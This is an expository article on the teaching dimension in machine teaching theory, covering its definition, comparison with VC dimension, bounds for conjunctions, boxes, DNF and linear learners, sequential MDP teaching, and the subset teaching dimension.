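# Teaching dimension: how many examples it takes to teach a learner, from noise-free labels to Markov decision processes

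## What does the teaching dimension measure?

The teaching dimension comes from computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data a learner needs. A teacher knows which rule in a known set of possible rules is correct, and can convey it only by showing examples. The teaching dimension of the set is the fewest examples the teacher needs to single out the rule that is hardest to teach.

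A teacher who knows a rule can often just state it, but some teachers have to use examples. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) describe a geologist teaching students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She knows the boundaries between these kinds but cannot copy them into her students' minds, so she picks out rock samples. Sometimes the teacher cannot state the rule at all. Someone who wants a program to extract certain facts from web documents can recognise those facts and point to typical ones without being able to write down the model the program needs.

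### The definition

An *instance* is anything that can be labeled, such as a rock, an email or a number. The basic theory uses two labels, positive and negative. A *concept* is a rule that gives every instance a label, and a *concept class* C is the set of concepts that might be the target. Teacher and learner both know the class, but only the teacher knows which concept is the target. An example is an instance together with its label under the target. A *consistent learner* only picks concepts from the class that agree with every example it has seen. If several agree, the theory doesn't specify which one the learner picks.

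A *teaching set* for a concept c is a set S of examples with which c agrees and no other concept in the class does. Write Cons(S, C) for the concepts in C that agree with all of S, and |S| for the number of examples in S. The teaching dimension, or TD, is then

TD(C) = max over c in C of min { |S| : Cons(S, C) = {c} }.

The minimum reflects the teacher's search for the shortest lesson for a given target. The maximum over targets makes the teaching dimension a worst-case measure.

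In one small class, the instances are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the concept c_t labels a number positive when it is at least t, with t running from 1 to 11. To teach c_7, the teacher shows that 6 is negative and 7 is positive. Neither example is enough alone, since "7 is positive" also fits c_1 through c_6, and "6 is negative" also fits c_8 through c_11. The concept c_1 needs only the example that 1 is positive, and c_11 needs only the example that 10 is negative. The hardest concepts need two examples, so the TD of the class is 2.

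Two pairs of researchers developed this idea independently. Goldman and Kearns (1992) gave the definition its present name and form in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. They had presented a first version at a workshop in 1991, and published the journal version in 1995. Shinohara and Miyano (1990) called a teaching set a "key" in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1991. They called a class "teachable by examples" if key size grows at most polynomially with instance length.

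Both pairs required the lesson to work for every consistent learner. Goldman and Kearns did so to rule out *collusion*, in which the teacher and learner agree beforehand on a code that identifies the target by the choice of examples. If they had numbered the concepts and the instances, for example, the teacher could convey the fifth concept by showing the fifth instance, whatever its label. One example would then be enough for any class, so the number of examples needed would not measure anything about the class. When every consistent learner must succeed, the labels of the examples have to rule out every other concept in the class.

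That requirement also means the teacher needs at most |C| − 1 examples. Any two concepts differ on at least one instance, so the teacher can eliminate each of the other |C| − 1 concepts with one example.

### A threshold on a line

The usual example of how much a teacher helps replaces the ten whole numbers with all the real numbers from 0 to 1. The target is a threshold θ, and an instance x is positive exactly when x ≥ θ. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, compared three ways of getting examples for this problem, and the later overview by Zhu and others quantified the comparison.

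In the first case, the learner receives examples drawn uniformly at random from the interval. These n examples divide the interval into n + 1 pieces with an average length of 1/(n + 1), and the learner knows only which piece contains θ. The error in its estimate is therefore of order 1/n, so getting within 0.001 of the threshold takes on the order of 1,000 examples.

A learner that can choose its own instances and ask for their labels needs far fewer examples. It first asks about the midpoint, 0.5. If the answer is "positive", θ lies in the lower half and the learner asks about 0.25 next; if "negative", it asks about 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that can still contain θ, so the error after n questions is of order 1/2ⁿ, and about 10 questions reduce it to 0.001.

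The teacher needs two examples, a negative one at θ − ε/2 and a positive one at θ + ε/2, where ε is the desired accuracy. Any learner consistent with both must place the threshold between them, so it cannot be wrong by more than ε. Making ε a thousand times smaller moves the examples closer together but doesn't require more of them. Zhu explains that a learner asking its own questions needs more examples because it has to explore to find the boundary, whereas the teacher already knows where it is.

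On a continuous line, though, two examples are enough only to teach θ to within ε. No finite set of examples can identify θ exactly, because some other threshold always fits between the closest negative and the closest positive. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) treats a version of this class, the intervals [0, a], and notes that a teaching set for any of them must contain an infinite sequence of points converging to a from above. The TD of that class is therefore infinite. On a finite grid, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 10, two examples identify the target exactly.

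### Random examples and the VC dimension

The standard model of learning from random examples, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is now usually called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The learner aims to produce a classifier that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has an error rate of at most ε (Hanneke, 2015, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*). The error rate is the chance of mislabelling a new instance from the same source. The learner must meet this goal for any distribution of instances, and its *sample complexity* is the number of random examples it needs to do so.

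A consistent learner's estimate of the threshold θ can be off by more than ε only if at least one side of θ has no example within ε of it. For a given side, n examples drawn uniformly at random all miss this region with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance of failure is therefore at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below 2e^(−εn), and this bound falls to δ once n reaches (1/ε) ln(2/δ). For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,700 examples, more than the 1,000 above because it comes with a 95% guarantee.

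Other classes need more examples, and how many more depends on the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of instances if every possible labelling of the set matches some concept in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point strictly inside the interval, since a threshold can lie on either side of it. They can't shatter a pair, because no threshold makes the smaller number positive and the larger one negative, so their VC dimension is 1.

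For a class of VC dimension d, the classical upper bound, which *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) restates, is that every consistent learner succeeds with a constant times

(1/ε) (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

random examples. No learner can do with fewer than order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Hanneke closed the remaining gap, a factor of log(1/ε), by constructing a learner that attains the lower figure up to a constant. Up to constants, then, the VC dimension settles how many random examples a class demands when the target belongs to it.

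### Two measures that can come apart

Goldman and Kearns showed that a class C can be easy to learn from random examples and still have a teaching dimension of |C| − 1, the maximum possible.

Suppose a class over n instances contains n *singletons*, each of which labels a different instance positive and the rest negative, and the empty concept, which labels every instance negative. No concept labels two instances positive, so the class cannot shatter a pair, and its VC dimension is 1. One positive example is enough to teach a singleton. Teaching the empty concept takes all n examples, because each is negative and rules out only one singleton. The TD of this class of n + 1 concepts is therefore n.

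A learner with random examples needs fewer of them for this class because it is allowed to be slightly wrong. Suppose that the target is the empty concept and the learner guesses the singleton for the fifth instance. The guess is wrong only on that instance. If the instance is rare, the mistake hardly matters, and if it is common, a random example will soon refute the guess. The TD of this class is large because the learner must identify the target exactly, with no allowance for rare mistakes. A large TD therefore need not mean that a class is hard to learn in practice.

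Shinohara and Miyano found nearly the same construction using binary strings. The hard concept in their class contains only the empty string, and every other concept contains the empty string and one other string. A teacher must show all 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 non-empty strings of up to n digits to teach the hard concept, though the class is learnable from a polynomial number of random examples. They proved that every class that is teachable in their sense is learnable, and this class shows that the converse is false.

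Removing a single concept from a class can also lower the TD sharply, whereas it lowers the VC dimension by at most one. For example, removing the empty concept from the singletons lowers the TD from n to 1. Goldman and Kearns proved that every class with a TD of |C| − 1 contains a concept whose removal leaves a class with a TD of 1.

In the other direction, a class can be hard to learn from random examples and as easy to teach as possible. The recipe is to start with d instances that the class shatters, which takes 2^d concepts, and then to give each concept an additional instance that it alone labels positive. For d = 2 the class looks like this:

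| Concept | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| c₁ | − | + | − | − | − | + |
| c₂ | − | − | + | − | + | − |
| c₃ | − | − | − | + | + | + |

The last two columns contain every combination of labels, so the VC dimension is 2. The teacher can teach c₂ with one example, x₂ labeled positive, because no other concept is consistent with it. The same construction with d = 20 gives more than a million concepts, a VC dimension of 20 and a TD of 1. No finite class of the same size can have a larger ratio of VC dimension to TD, because shattering d instances takes at least 2^d concepts and any class with more than one concept has a TD of at least 1.

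The two measures are not wholly independent. Goldman and Kearns proved that, for a class of VC dimension d,

TD(C) ≤ d + |C| − 2^d.

The teacher first shows d instances that the class shatters. These examples eliminate all but one of the 2^d concepts that realise the different labellings of those instances. At most |C| − 2^d other concepts remain, and the teacher eliminates them one by one, so d + |C| − 2^d examples are enough. For the singletons with the empty concept, this bound is 1 + (n + 1) − 2 = n, which equals the teaching dimension. For large classes with a small VC dimension, it is only slightly better than the trivial upper bound. Teaching and the VC dimension are more closely related for learners that know they have a teacher.

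### What the definition assumes

The two examples for the threshold depend on several conditions, and most of them fail somewhere in practice.

The teacher knows the target. A teacher that did not would have to find it first, like a learner that asks its own questions. Goldman and Kearns observed that such a learner needs at least TD(C) questions to identify every target exactly. It may need many more, as with binary search on a fine grid, where the teacher still needs only two examples.

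The target belongs to the class, which both the teacher and the learner know. If the target is outside the class, a lesson may leave the learner with no concept that fits the examples, or with a wrong one that does. The theory of learning from random examples treats this as a separate, *agnostic* setting, in which the learner only tries to do about as well as the best concept in the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical number of examples for this setting as order d/ε², compared with order d/ε when the target is in the class. At ε = 0.01, the first is a hundred times the second, ignoring constants.

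The teaching dimension requires every label to be correct, because a wrong label eliminates the target and no later example can restore it. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has no fixed label, so teaching its bias requires a different definition.

The teaching dimension assumes that the teacher can show any instance, and it counts each one equally. A teacher of text classification may have to pick from a fixed pool of documents, which might hold nothing near the boundary. The learner's perception also matters. Zhu considered a learner that finds two examples harder to absorb the closer together they are. He set the effort of a lesson at c/ε, where ε is the distance between its two examples and the constant c reflects how poor the learner's perception is, and added log ε for the remaining uncertainty about the threshold. The total, log ε + c/ε, is smallest at ε = c, so the best lesson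 for this learner places its two examples a distance c apart.

Finally, as Walsh and Goschin (2012) describe the classical model in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, the learner receives helpful examples but does not know that anyone selected them. It therefore infers nothing from the selection. For example, it does not rule out a singleton target because no positive example has appeared yet. The teacher knows nothing about the learner except that it is consistent.

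An example can teach the right answer even if its label is false. Suppose a learner fits a line y = θx by ridge regression, which pulls its estimate towards zero. If θ is 2, the example (1, 2) is on the line, but a ridge learner with a penalty of 1 estimates from it that θ is 1. Zhu and colleagues show that one example is still enough if the teacher knows the penalty and overstates the label. Here the teacher would show (1, 4), which is not on the line but leads the learner to estimate θ correctly as 2. Knowing how the learner works can also reduce the number of examples needed. A support vector machine that always picks the boundary with the widest margin can learn a flat boundary in d dimensions from two points, although the VC dimension of such boundaries is d + 1.

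### Examples that come as a sequence

In many tasks, an example is the outcome of an action, and the teacher cannot jump straight to the situation it wants to show. The standard model for such tasks is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

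A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, usually based on the current state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the record of states, actions and rewards in the order they occurred. A *demonstration* is a sequence of states and actions that a teacher or expert produces and the learner sees.

One example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid, a standard test problem that Walsh and Goschin also use. The taxi starts in the central cell and can move up, down, left or right, pick up a passenger or drop one off. In this example, a passenger waits in the bottom-left corner and wants to go to the top-right one, there are no walls in the way, and the only reward comes on delivery. A state records where the taxi and the passenger are. Under an optimal policy, the taxi might drive two cells down and two left, pick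 up the passenger, drive four cells right and four up, and drop the passenger off. Those 14 actions and the states between them are a demonstration when they are shown to a learner.

The earlier terms still apply if an instance is a state paired with an action, and its label is what happens next. A teacher who can choose any instance could show with one example that picking up works in the bottom-left corner, but a teacher driving the taxi needs four steps to get there and a fifth to pick up. The 14-step demonstration doesn't show what would happen in the top-left corner, because the taxi never goes there.

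## How many examples do common classes need when labels are exact?

Goldman and Kearns worked out how many examples it takes to teach several common classes of rules. The simplest are conjunctions, which require several conditions to hold at once.

### Conjunctions

Suppose an instance consists of n variables, each on (1) or off (0). A *monotone conjunction* picks some of the variables and labels an instance positive exactly when all of those are on. The variables it picks are called relevant, and the rest irrelevant. Walsh and Goschin study these rules because they can describe when an action will work. For example, a taxi can pick up a passenger only if it is empty and in the passenger's cell.

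When n = 5, the class has 2⁵ = 32 concepts, one for each subset of the variables, including the empty conjunction, which labels everything positive. If the target is "v₂ and v₅", the teacher starts with the positive example 01001, in which only the relevant variables are on. Any conjunction that includes v₁, v₃ or v₄ would label this instance negative, so the example eliminates 28 concepts. The four that remain are "v₂ and v₅", "v₂", "v₅" and the empty conjunction.

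The teacher then sets one relevant variable to 0 at a time. The negative instance 00001 rules out "v₅" and the empty conjunction. The negative instance 01000 rules out "v₂", which leaves only the target after three examples.

Teaching a conjunction of r out of n variables takes one positive example and r negative ones. No smaller set works if at least one variable is irrelevant. Without a positive example, the learner could still believe that all n variables are relevant. With only r − 1 negative examples, the learner could believe a shorter conjunction than the target. Each negative example has at least one relevant variable off, so the conjunction of one such variable from each example labels all the negative examples correctly. It also labels every positive example correctly, because its variables are a subset of the target's. But it has at most r − 1 variables, so it differs from the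 target.

If all n variables are relevant, the teacher can leave out the positive example, so a target with r relevant variables needs min(r + 1, n) examples. The hardest targets need n examples, so the teaching dimension of the class is n. The VC dimension is also n. The n instances with exactly one variable off form a shattered set, since a conjunction can include or omit each variable independently.

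General conjunctions may also require a variable to be off, so the example 01001 no longer rules out "v₂ and v₅ and not v₁". The teacher adds a second positive example, 11111, which keeps the relevant variables as they were and reverses the others. A variable that takes both values in positive examples cannot be relevant. The two negative examples stay the same, for a total of four examples. Goldman and Kearns proved that a target with r relevant variables needs min(r + 2, n + 1) examples. When every variable is relevant, there is nothing to reverse, so one positive example is enough.

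The formula assumes that the class contains no self-contradictory conjunction, such as "v₁ and not v₁", which would label every instance negative. Teaching that concept would take all 2ⁿ instances, as it does for the empty concept among the singletons. Each conjunction that fixes all n variables is a singleton, and only its one positive instance can rule it out.

### Random examples, questions and mistakes

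Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, put numbers on the teacher's advantage for general conjunctions over six variables. There are 3⁶ = 729 of these, since each variable must be on, must be off, or doesn't matter. A consistent learner that receives random examples will have an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ after

(1/ε)(n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

of them, which comes to 96 for ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. A learner that asks for the labels of instances it chooses needs between 10 and 64 questions. A teacher needs at most 7 examples.

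The range for the questions is wide because a conjunction that fixes all six variables is positive on just one of the 64 instances, and a learner may have to try almost all of them to find it. The figure of 96 random examples is a guarantee that covers every distribution, and many distributions would require fewer. For this class, a teacher removes the factor 1/ε and lets the learner identify the target exactly, but both 96 and 7 come from formulas that grow in proportion to n, the number of variables, so the worst-case number of examples still grows with n.

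Another standard approach, used in Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), counts the mistakes of a learner that predicts each label before seeing the true one. A simple learner for monotone conjunctions starts by treating all n variables as relevant and drops any variable that is off in a positive example. It never wrongly predicts "positive", so it learns only from positive examples, and it makes at most n − r mistakes. In the five-variable case, it would reach the target after the single example 01001.

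A teacher who must satisfy every consistent learner cannot stop there. Another learner might respond to 01001 by guessing "v₂", and only a negative example would correct it. Walsh and Goschin trace the difference to the fact that the teaching dimension assumes nothing about a learner's default predictions. (One positive example would also be enough for a learner that knew it had an optimal teacher.)

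A teacher helps most when most variables are irrelevant. If only two variables matter, the teacher needs three examples, however many irrelevant variables there are. Without a teacher, an unlucky order of examples can lead the simple learner to make 998 mistakes on 1,000 variables, one for each irrelevant variable. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, which multiplies or divides the weights of variables after a mistake, reduces the worst case to order r log n mistakes, where r of the n variables are relevant.

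### Boxes, lists and combinations of conjunctions

Teaching a box on a d-dimensional grid takes 2 + 2d examples, or six for a rectangle in the plane, regardless of the grid's size. The target labels the points inside the box positive. Goldman and Kearns's teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples, so any consistent box must include the whole target. For each of the 2d faces, the teacher then shows a negative point just outside it, so no consistent box can extend further. A box at the edge of the grid needs fewer negative examples.

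A *monotone decision list* checks variables in a fixed order, and the first one that is on decides the label. For example, a list might give a positive label if v₃ is on, otherwise a negative label if v₁ is on, and so on, with negative as the default. The teacher first shows n instances, each with a single variable on, to reveal every variable's label. Teaching the order takes at most n − 1 more examples, for a total of at most 2n − 1. Each of these turns on one variable and all the later variables with the opposite label, and the resulting label shows that the first variable comes before the others. At least n examples are necessary because each reveals only one variable's label.

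A monotone formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) consists of monotone conjunctions, called terms, and is positive when at least one of them holds. The teacher can teach each term as a separate conjunction while keeping all variables outside it off. This also switches off every other term, since each must contain a variable outside the one being taught, or the formula would be redundant. A formula with k terms and ℓ variables in total, counting repetitions, therefore needs at most ℓ + k examples. The learner has to know k, as Goldman and Kearns stress, because examples can force it to add a term but can't stop it from adding more.

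They also proved a general bound for classes closed under exclusive-or, meaning that if two concepts are in the class, so is the concept that is positive exactly where those two disagree. Suppose some wrong concept g still fits all the examples so far, and the teacher shows an instance x on which g differs from the target f. Every other remaining wrong concept h that gets x right has a partner, the exclusive-or of f, g and h, which fits the earlier examples but gets x wrong. Different concepts have different partners, so each such example eliminates at least half of the remaining wrong concepts. One such class consists of 2ⁿ rules, each positive when an odd number of variables in a particular set are on, and n examples are enough to teach any of them.

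| Class | Examples needed | What the symbols mean |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone conjunctions | min(r + 1, n) | r relevant variables out of n |
| General conjunctions | min(r + 2, n + 1) | as above |
| Boxes on a grid | 2 + 2d for the hardest boxes | d dimensions |
| Monotone decision lists | n to 2n − 1 for the hardest lists | n variables |
| Monotone DNF with k terms | at most ℓ + k | ℓ variables over all terms |
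| Classes closed under exclusive-or | at most ⌊log₂(\|C\| − 1)⌋ + 1 | \|C\| concepts |

### Classes with exponentially long lessons

Goldman and Kearns asked whether richer classes, such as monotone circuits of polynomial size, also have a polynomial teaching dimension. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that the teaching dimension is exponential even for monotone formulae of polynomial size, which are simpler than circuits. These formulae combine variables with "and" and "or" but never "not", and their length is at most a fixed power of the number of variables.

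A short DNF formula can need more than a thousand examples. In one such case, 20 variables are grouped into ten pairs, and the target is positive when both variables in at least one pair are on. Adding an eleventh term, the conjunction of one variable from each pair, changes the formula's value on exactly one instance, the one in which only those ten variables are on. Switching on any other variable would complete a pair, so the target would already be positive. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose the ten variables, and each gives a formula that differs from the target on a different instance, so the teacher has to show all 1,024 instances. If the learner knows that the formula has only ten terms, the bound above gives at most 30 examples.

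The explosion occurs when a target has many near-copies in the class, which is also why the empty concept needs a long lesson among the singletons. Such targets may be rare. In that class of n + 1 concepts, the average number of examples needed over all targets is only 2n/(n + 1), which is below 2. Frank Balbach found that for DNF formulas with two terms, this average grows only linearly with the number of variables. *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, by Lee, Servedio and Wan, extends the analysis to formulas with more terms.

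### Finding a short lesson

Even when a short lesson exists, the teacher may be unable to find it. The teacher wants the fewest instances that together rule out every wrong concept. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP.

A teacher can approximate the shortest lesson by repeatedly showing the instance that eliminates the most remaining wrong concepts. By a theorem of Václav Chvátal, this greedy method gives a lesson that is longer than the shortest one by at most a logarithmic factor. But it needs an explicit list of all the concepts, and the list for conjunctions has 3ⁿ entries. For conjunctions, a known procedure constructs the shortest lesson without the list. Goldman and Kearns left open whether any natural class with short descriptions lacks an efficient procedure of this kind.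 Servedio showed that the intersections of two *halfspaces* (a halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary) are such a class, because computing even the length of the shortest lesson is NP-hard.

Greedy methods have also been used to bound how large a teaching set the *easiest* concept in a class can need, which matters for schemes that teach the easiest concepts first. Researchers conjecture that a constant times the VC dimension d is always enough, but the best proven bound was of order d² when *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) was written. The proofs of the general bounds used a greedy algorithm that doesn't start from a given target. At each step, it chooses k instances and their labels to leave as few concepts as possible, but at least one.

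Compton and colleagues proved that this algorithm can't settle the conjecture if k is small. For k = 1, they built a class of rectangles in the plane, with VC dimension at most 4, arranged in N levels. Each level contains more than twice as many rectangles as all the lower levels combined, and its rectangles share a central point that lies outside every rectangle in the lower levels. The algorithm first labels the top level's central point negative, because this removes the largest level at once. The lower levels remain intact, so it has to repeat the step for each of them. It therefore uses at least N examples, which is of order log |C|, no better than simple halving.

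For k between 2 and a small constant fraction of d, they found classes on which the number still grows like log log |C|. Neither construction refutes the conjecture, because each contains a concept with a small teaching set that the algorithm fails to find.

### When the teacher knows the learner's algorithm

These numbers all assume that the learner might hold any concept consistent with the examples. Most machine learning programs instead pick one answer by minimising a formula, and a teacher who knows the formula can choose examples accordingly. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) therefore defines the teaching dimension of a target for a given learning algorithm as the size of the smallest training set from which the algorithm returns exactly that target. The classical definition is the special case in which the algorithm returns every consistent concept.

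A linear learner bases its predictions on a weighted sum x·θ of an instance's features x, and it learns by choosing the weights θ. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

Σ ½(xᵢ·θ − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The sum measures how badly the weights fit the examples, and the last term penalizes large weights, with strength λ. Liu and Zhu proved that one example is enough to teach any nonzero weights θ*, however many there are. The teacher can show the instance x = θ* with the label y = ‖θ*‖² + λ. As in the earlier example with a single weight, the teacher overstates the label. If θ* is (3, 4) and λ is 1, the instance (3, 4) gets the label 26 instead of 25.

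When a linear learner penalizes large weights, a single labeled example can determine all of them, however many there are. The penalty pushes the weights to zero in every direction the example gives no information about, so the learned weight vector must be a multiple of the example's input x, and the label determines which multiple. Without the penalty, teaching d weights takes at least d examples.

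A support vector machine (SVM), which classifies instances by the sign of x·θ, can need many more examples for the same weights. It replaces the squared error with max(0, 1 − y(x·θ)), where y is +1 or −1. At the minimum, the pull of the examples on the weights must balance the penalty. An example exerts no pull once y(x·θ*) exceeds 1, so it contributes at most 1 to this balance, while the penalty contributes λ‖θ*‖². The teacher therefore needs at least λ‖θ*‖² examples, and Liu and Zhu showed that this number, rounded up, is enough. For θ* = (3, 4) and λ = 1, the lesson consists of 25 identical copies of the positive instance (0.12, 0.16).

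Most users of a classifier care only about its boundary, which stays the same if all the weights double. One positive example in the direction of θ* teaches the SVM the right boundary for every value of λ. The ridge lesson, however, depends on λ. If λ is actually 5 instead of 1, the example with label 26 leads a ridge learner to about (2.6, 3.5) instead of (3, 4).

*The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner without a penalty. A perceptron minimises max(0, −y(x·θ)), so all weights that put every example on the correct side of the boundary, or on the boundary, are equally good. The teacher therefore has to choose examples that determine the boundary. For θ* = (3, 4), the points (4, −3) and (−4, 3) lie on the boundary in opposite directions. If the teacher labels both positive, only a boundary through both points fits. A third example,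 (3, 4), labelled positive, shows which side is positive. The same construction takes d + 1 examples in d dimensions.

| Learner | Examples for the exact weights (3, 4), λ = 1 | Examples for the boundary only |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | not a classifier |
| Support vector machine | 25 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 1 |
| Perceptron, no penalty | cannot fix the scale | 3 |

These figures are for learners whose boundary passes through the origin. If the learner can shift the boundary away from the origin, ridge regression needs two examples, and so do the other two penalised learners when the goal is to teach only the boundary. Two are enough even for a threshold on the real line, although no finite set of examples can teach such a threshold to every consistent learner.

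Curved boundaries take more examples to teach. A polynomial kernel of order k lets a perceptron use all products of k features, which makes it equivalent to a linear learner with (d + k − 1 choose k) weights. Ten features and k = 3 give 220 weights, and under a mild condition on the target, the number of examples needed is of the same order as the number of weights. A Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many weights, so no finite set of examples can teach the target exactly. Kumar and colleagues showed that, under smoothness assumptions on the data, a finite set can come within ε of the target's expected loss. The number of examples is d raised to a power of order log²(1/ε). Qian, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *The Teaching Dimension of Regularized Kernel Learners* that a penalty also helps here and can exponentially reduce the number of examples needed for approximate teaching.

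The target can also be what a program would learn from a large dataset. *Dataset distillation* is the search for a small artificial dataset that has nearly the same effect as the original. For kernel ridge regression, *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets* (2023) proves that such sets exist, with a size nearly proportional to the effective number of free parameters.

Most of these lessons use invented instances, and some use false labels. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025) describes a teacher with less freedom, a litigant who chooses which cases to bring before a higher court to change how a lower court will rule. The lower court is the known learner, but the higher court sets the labels, so the litigant can influence the outcome only by selecting cases.

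All the learners so far follow their own rules without error, but people and language models that learn from a few examples in a prompt make mistakes. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) therefore studies how to find a lesson that leads an error-prone learner to an approximately correct concept with high probability. Its algorithms for finding the best such lesson run in polynomial time for any fixed lesson size, but the exponent grows with that size, and much faster algorithms are impossible under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

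### When the learner only has to produce valid examples

Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, consider a weaker goal than identifying the target through exact weights or a correct boundary. In their model, a language is an infinite set of strings, and the learner knows a collection of languages that includes the target. The learner sees strings from the target and must produce new strings that also belong to it. It doesn't have to work out which language is the target, and it may produce strings from only a narrow part of that language.

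They proved that a finite collection never needs more than one example for this purpose. If all the languages have infinitely many strings in common, the learner can produce those and needs no examples. Otherwise, the teacher groups the target's strings by which languages in the collection contain them. There are only finitely many groups, so at least one contains infinitely many strings. The teacher shows one string from that group. Every language that contains this string also contains the rest of the group, so the learner can safely produce those strings.

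Identifying a language can take far more examples than generating valid strings from it, even for the same collection of languages. Suppose the collection contains the language of all binary strings and the seven languages that each leave out one string of fewer than three digits, counting the empty string. To teach the full language, the teacher must show all seven short strings, because each rules out only one alternative. The learner needs no examples to generate valid strings, because all eight languages contain every string of three or more digits. If the limit is ℓ digits instead of three, the collection has 2^ℓ languages, and identifying the full language takes 2^ℓ − 1 examples.

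For infinite collections of languages, the number of examples depends on what the learner must achieve. Earlier work had shown that if the languages can be listed one after another, the learner needs at most one example to produce only valid strings from then on. Mansouri and colleagues add two stricter goals. In *stable* generation, the learner's set of possible outputs must also stop changing. In *certifiable* generation, the learner must be able to tell from the examples that its outputs are valid. For every n, they found a collection that needs exactly n examples for both.

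For n = 3, whole numbers can stand in for strings. The collection contains the set of all whole numbers, every set of all the even numbers plus at most two odd ones, and every set of all the odd numbers plus at most two even ones. Suppose the target is the set of all whole numbers and the teacher shows 2 and 4. The learner can't be sure that 6 is valid, because the target might be the odd numbers plus 2 and 4. It can't be sure of any odd number either, because the target might be just the even numbers. A third even number rules out every set with at most two even numbers, so the learner can then safely produce even numbers forever.

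## How much is gained when the learner knows it is being taught?

Suppose a class contains n singletons and the empty concept, and the learner sees that x₁ is negative. A consistent learner can eliminate only the singleton {x₁}. A learner that knows its teacher is helpful can infer that the target is the empty concept, because the teacher would have taught a singleton by showing its positive instance, which is enough to identify it.

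Frank Balbach made this idea precise in 2008 for a learner that counts examples. Every singleton can be taught with one example, so when a second arrives, the learner concludes that the target is the empty concept. The longest lesson shrinks from n examples to two. Counting helps less with general conjunctions. If the class includes the contradictory conjunction, which labels everything negative, the lesson for that concept shrinks from 2ⁿ examples to n + 2, but no other lesson gets shorter. Zilles, Lange and colleagues proposed a learner that considers which examples the teacher chose instead of how many in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (2011).

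### The subset teaching dimension

Their *subset teaching dimension* (STD) is the number of examples needed when teacher and learner each reason that the other behaves optimally. The calculation begins with the smallest teaching sets for every concept, which serve as the first lessons, and then shortens them in rounds. In each round, the new lessons for a concept are the smallest parts of its old lessons that do not also occur in a lesson for some other concept. If L₀(c) stands for the smallest teaching sets for c, and Lₖ(c) for its lessons after k rounds, then Lₖ₊₁(c) contains the smallest sets S for which

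{c′ in C : S ⊆ S′ for some S′ in Lₖ(c′)} = {c}.

In each round, a learner that expects the lessons in Lₖ can recognise the target from such a part, so the teacher can leave out the rest. The learner can then expect these shorter lessons, which may allow the teacher to shorten them again. Lessons never get longer, so they eventually stop changing. The STD is then the length of the lesson for the hardest concept.

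One round is enough for the singletons and the empty concept. No singleton's lesson contains a negative example, so any one of the n negative examples in the empty concept's lesson is enough to identify the empty concept. The STD is therefore 1, while the TD is n.

Monotone conjunctions take two rounds. With five variables, a lesson for "v₂ and v₅" consists of the positive example 01001 and two negative ones. No lesson for another conjunction contains 01001 as a positive example, because the positive example in a lesson always has exactly the relevant variables set to 1. After the first round, the lesson shrinks to that example, and as Walsh and Goschin explain, the learner can infer the negative ones.

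The conjunction of all five variables is the exception. Its lesson consists of five negative examples, each with a different variable off. Any four of them also occur in a lesson for a conjunction of four variables, so the first round leaves the lesson unchanged. By the second round, every other lesson is a single positive example, so any negative example identifies the full conjunction. The teacher can show just that 11110 is negative. On its own, this example shows only that v₅ is relevant. The learner infers the rest from the teacher's choice not to show a positive example.

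Zilles and colleagues proved that the STD of general conjunctions is 2, however many variables there are. To teach "v₂ and v₅", the teacher shows that 01001 and 11111 are positive, and the learner concludes that the relevant variables are the two with the same value in both examples. Zilles and colleagues presume that most people would make the same guess. Even the contradictory conjunction needs only two examples instead of 2ⁿ.

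### What both sides have to assume

These short lessons work only if teacher and learner know the same class, work out the smallest teaching sets for all its concepts, and carry the reasoning through the same number of steps. The STD does not measure how hard it is to find those teaching sets.

A teacher who relies on the STD can fail if the learner is merely consistent, because such a learner, told that x₁ is negative, may guess the singleton for x₂. A learner can also go wrong if it expects a teacher but receives random examples. In a class with 1,000 singletons, if the target is a singleton and all instances are equally likely, the first example is negative 99.9% of the time, and the learner then wrongly settles on the empty concept.

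The teacher and learner can also disagree about how many rounds to go through. A learner that expects the original teaching sets can't interpret the single negative example 11110, because it occurs in lessons for all 16 conjunctions that include v₅. With noisy labels, the same reasoning leads to the noisy subset teaching dimension (NSTD), and the learner must also know when the teacher would stop.

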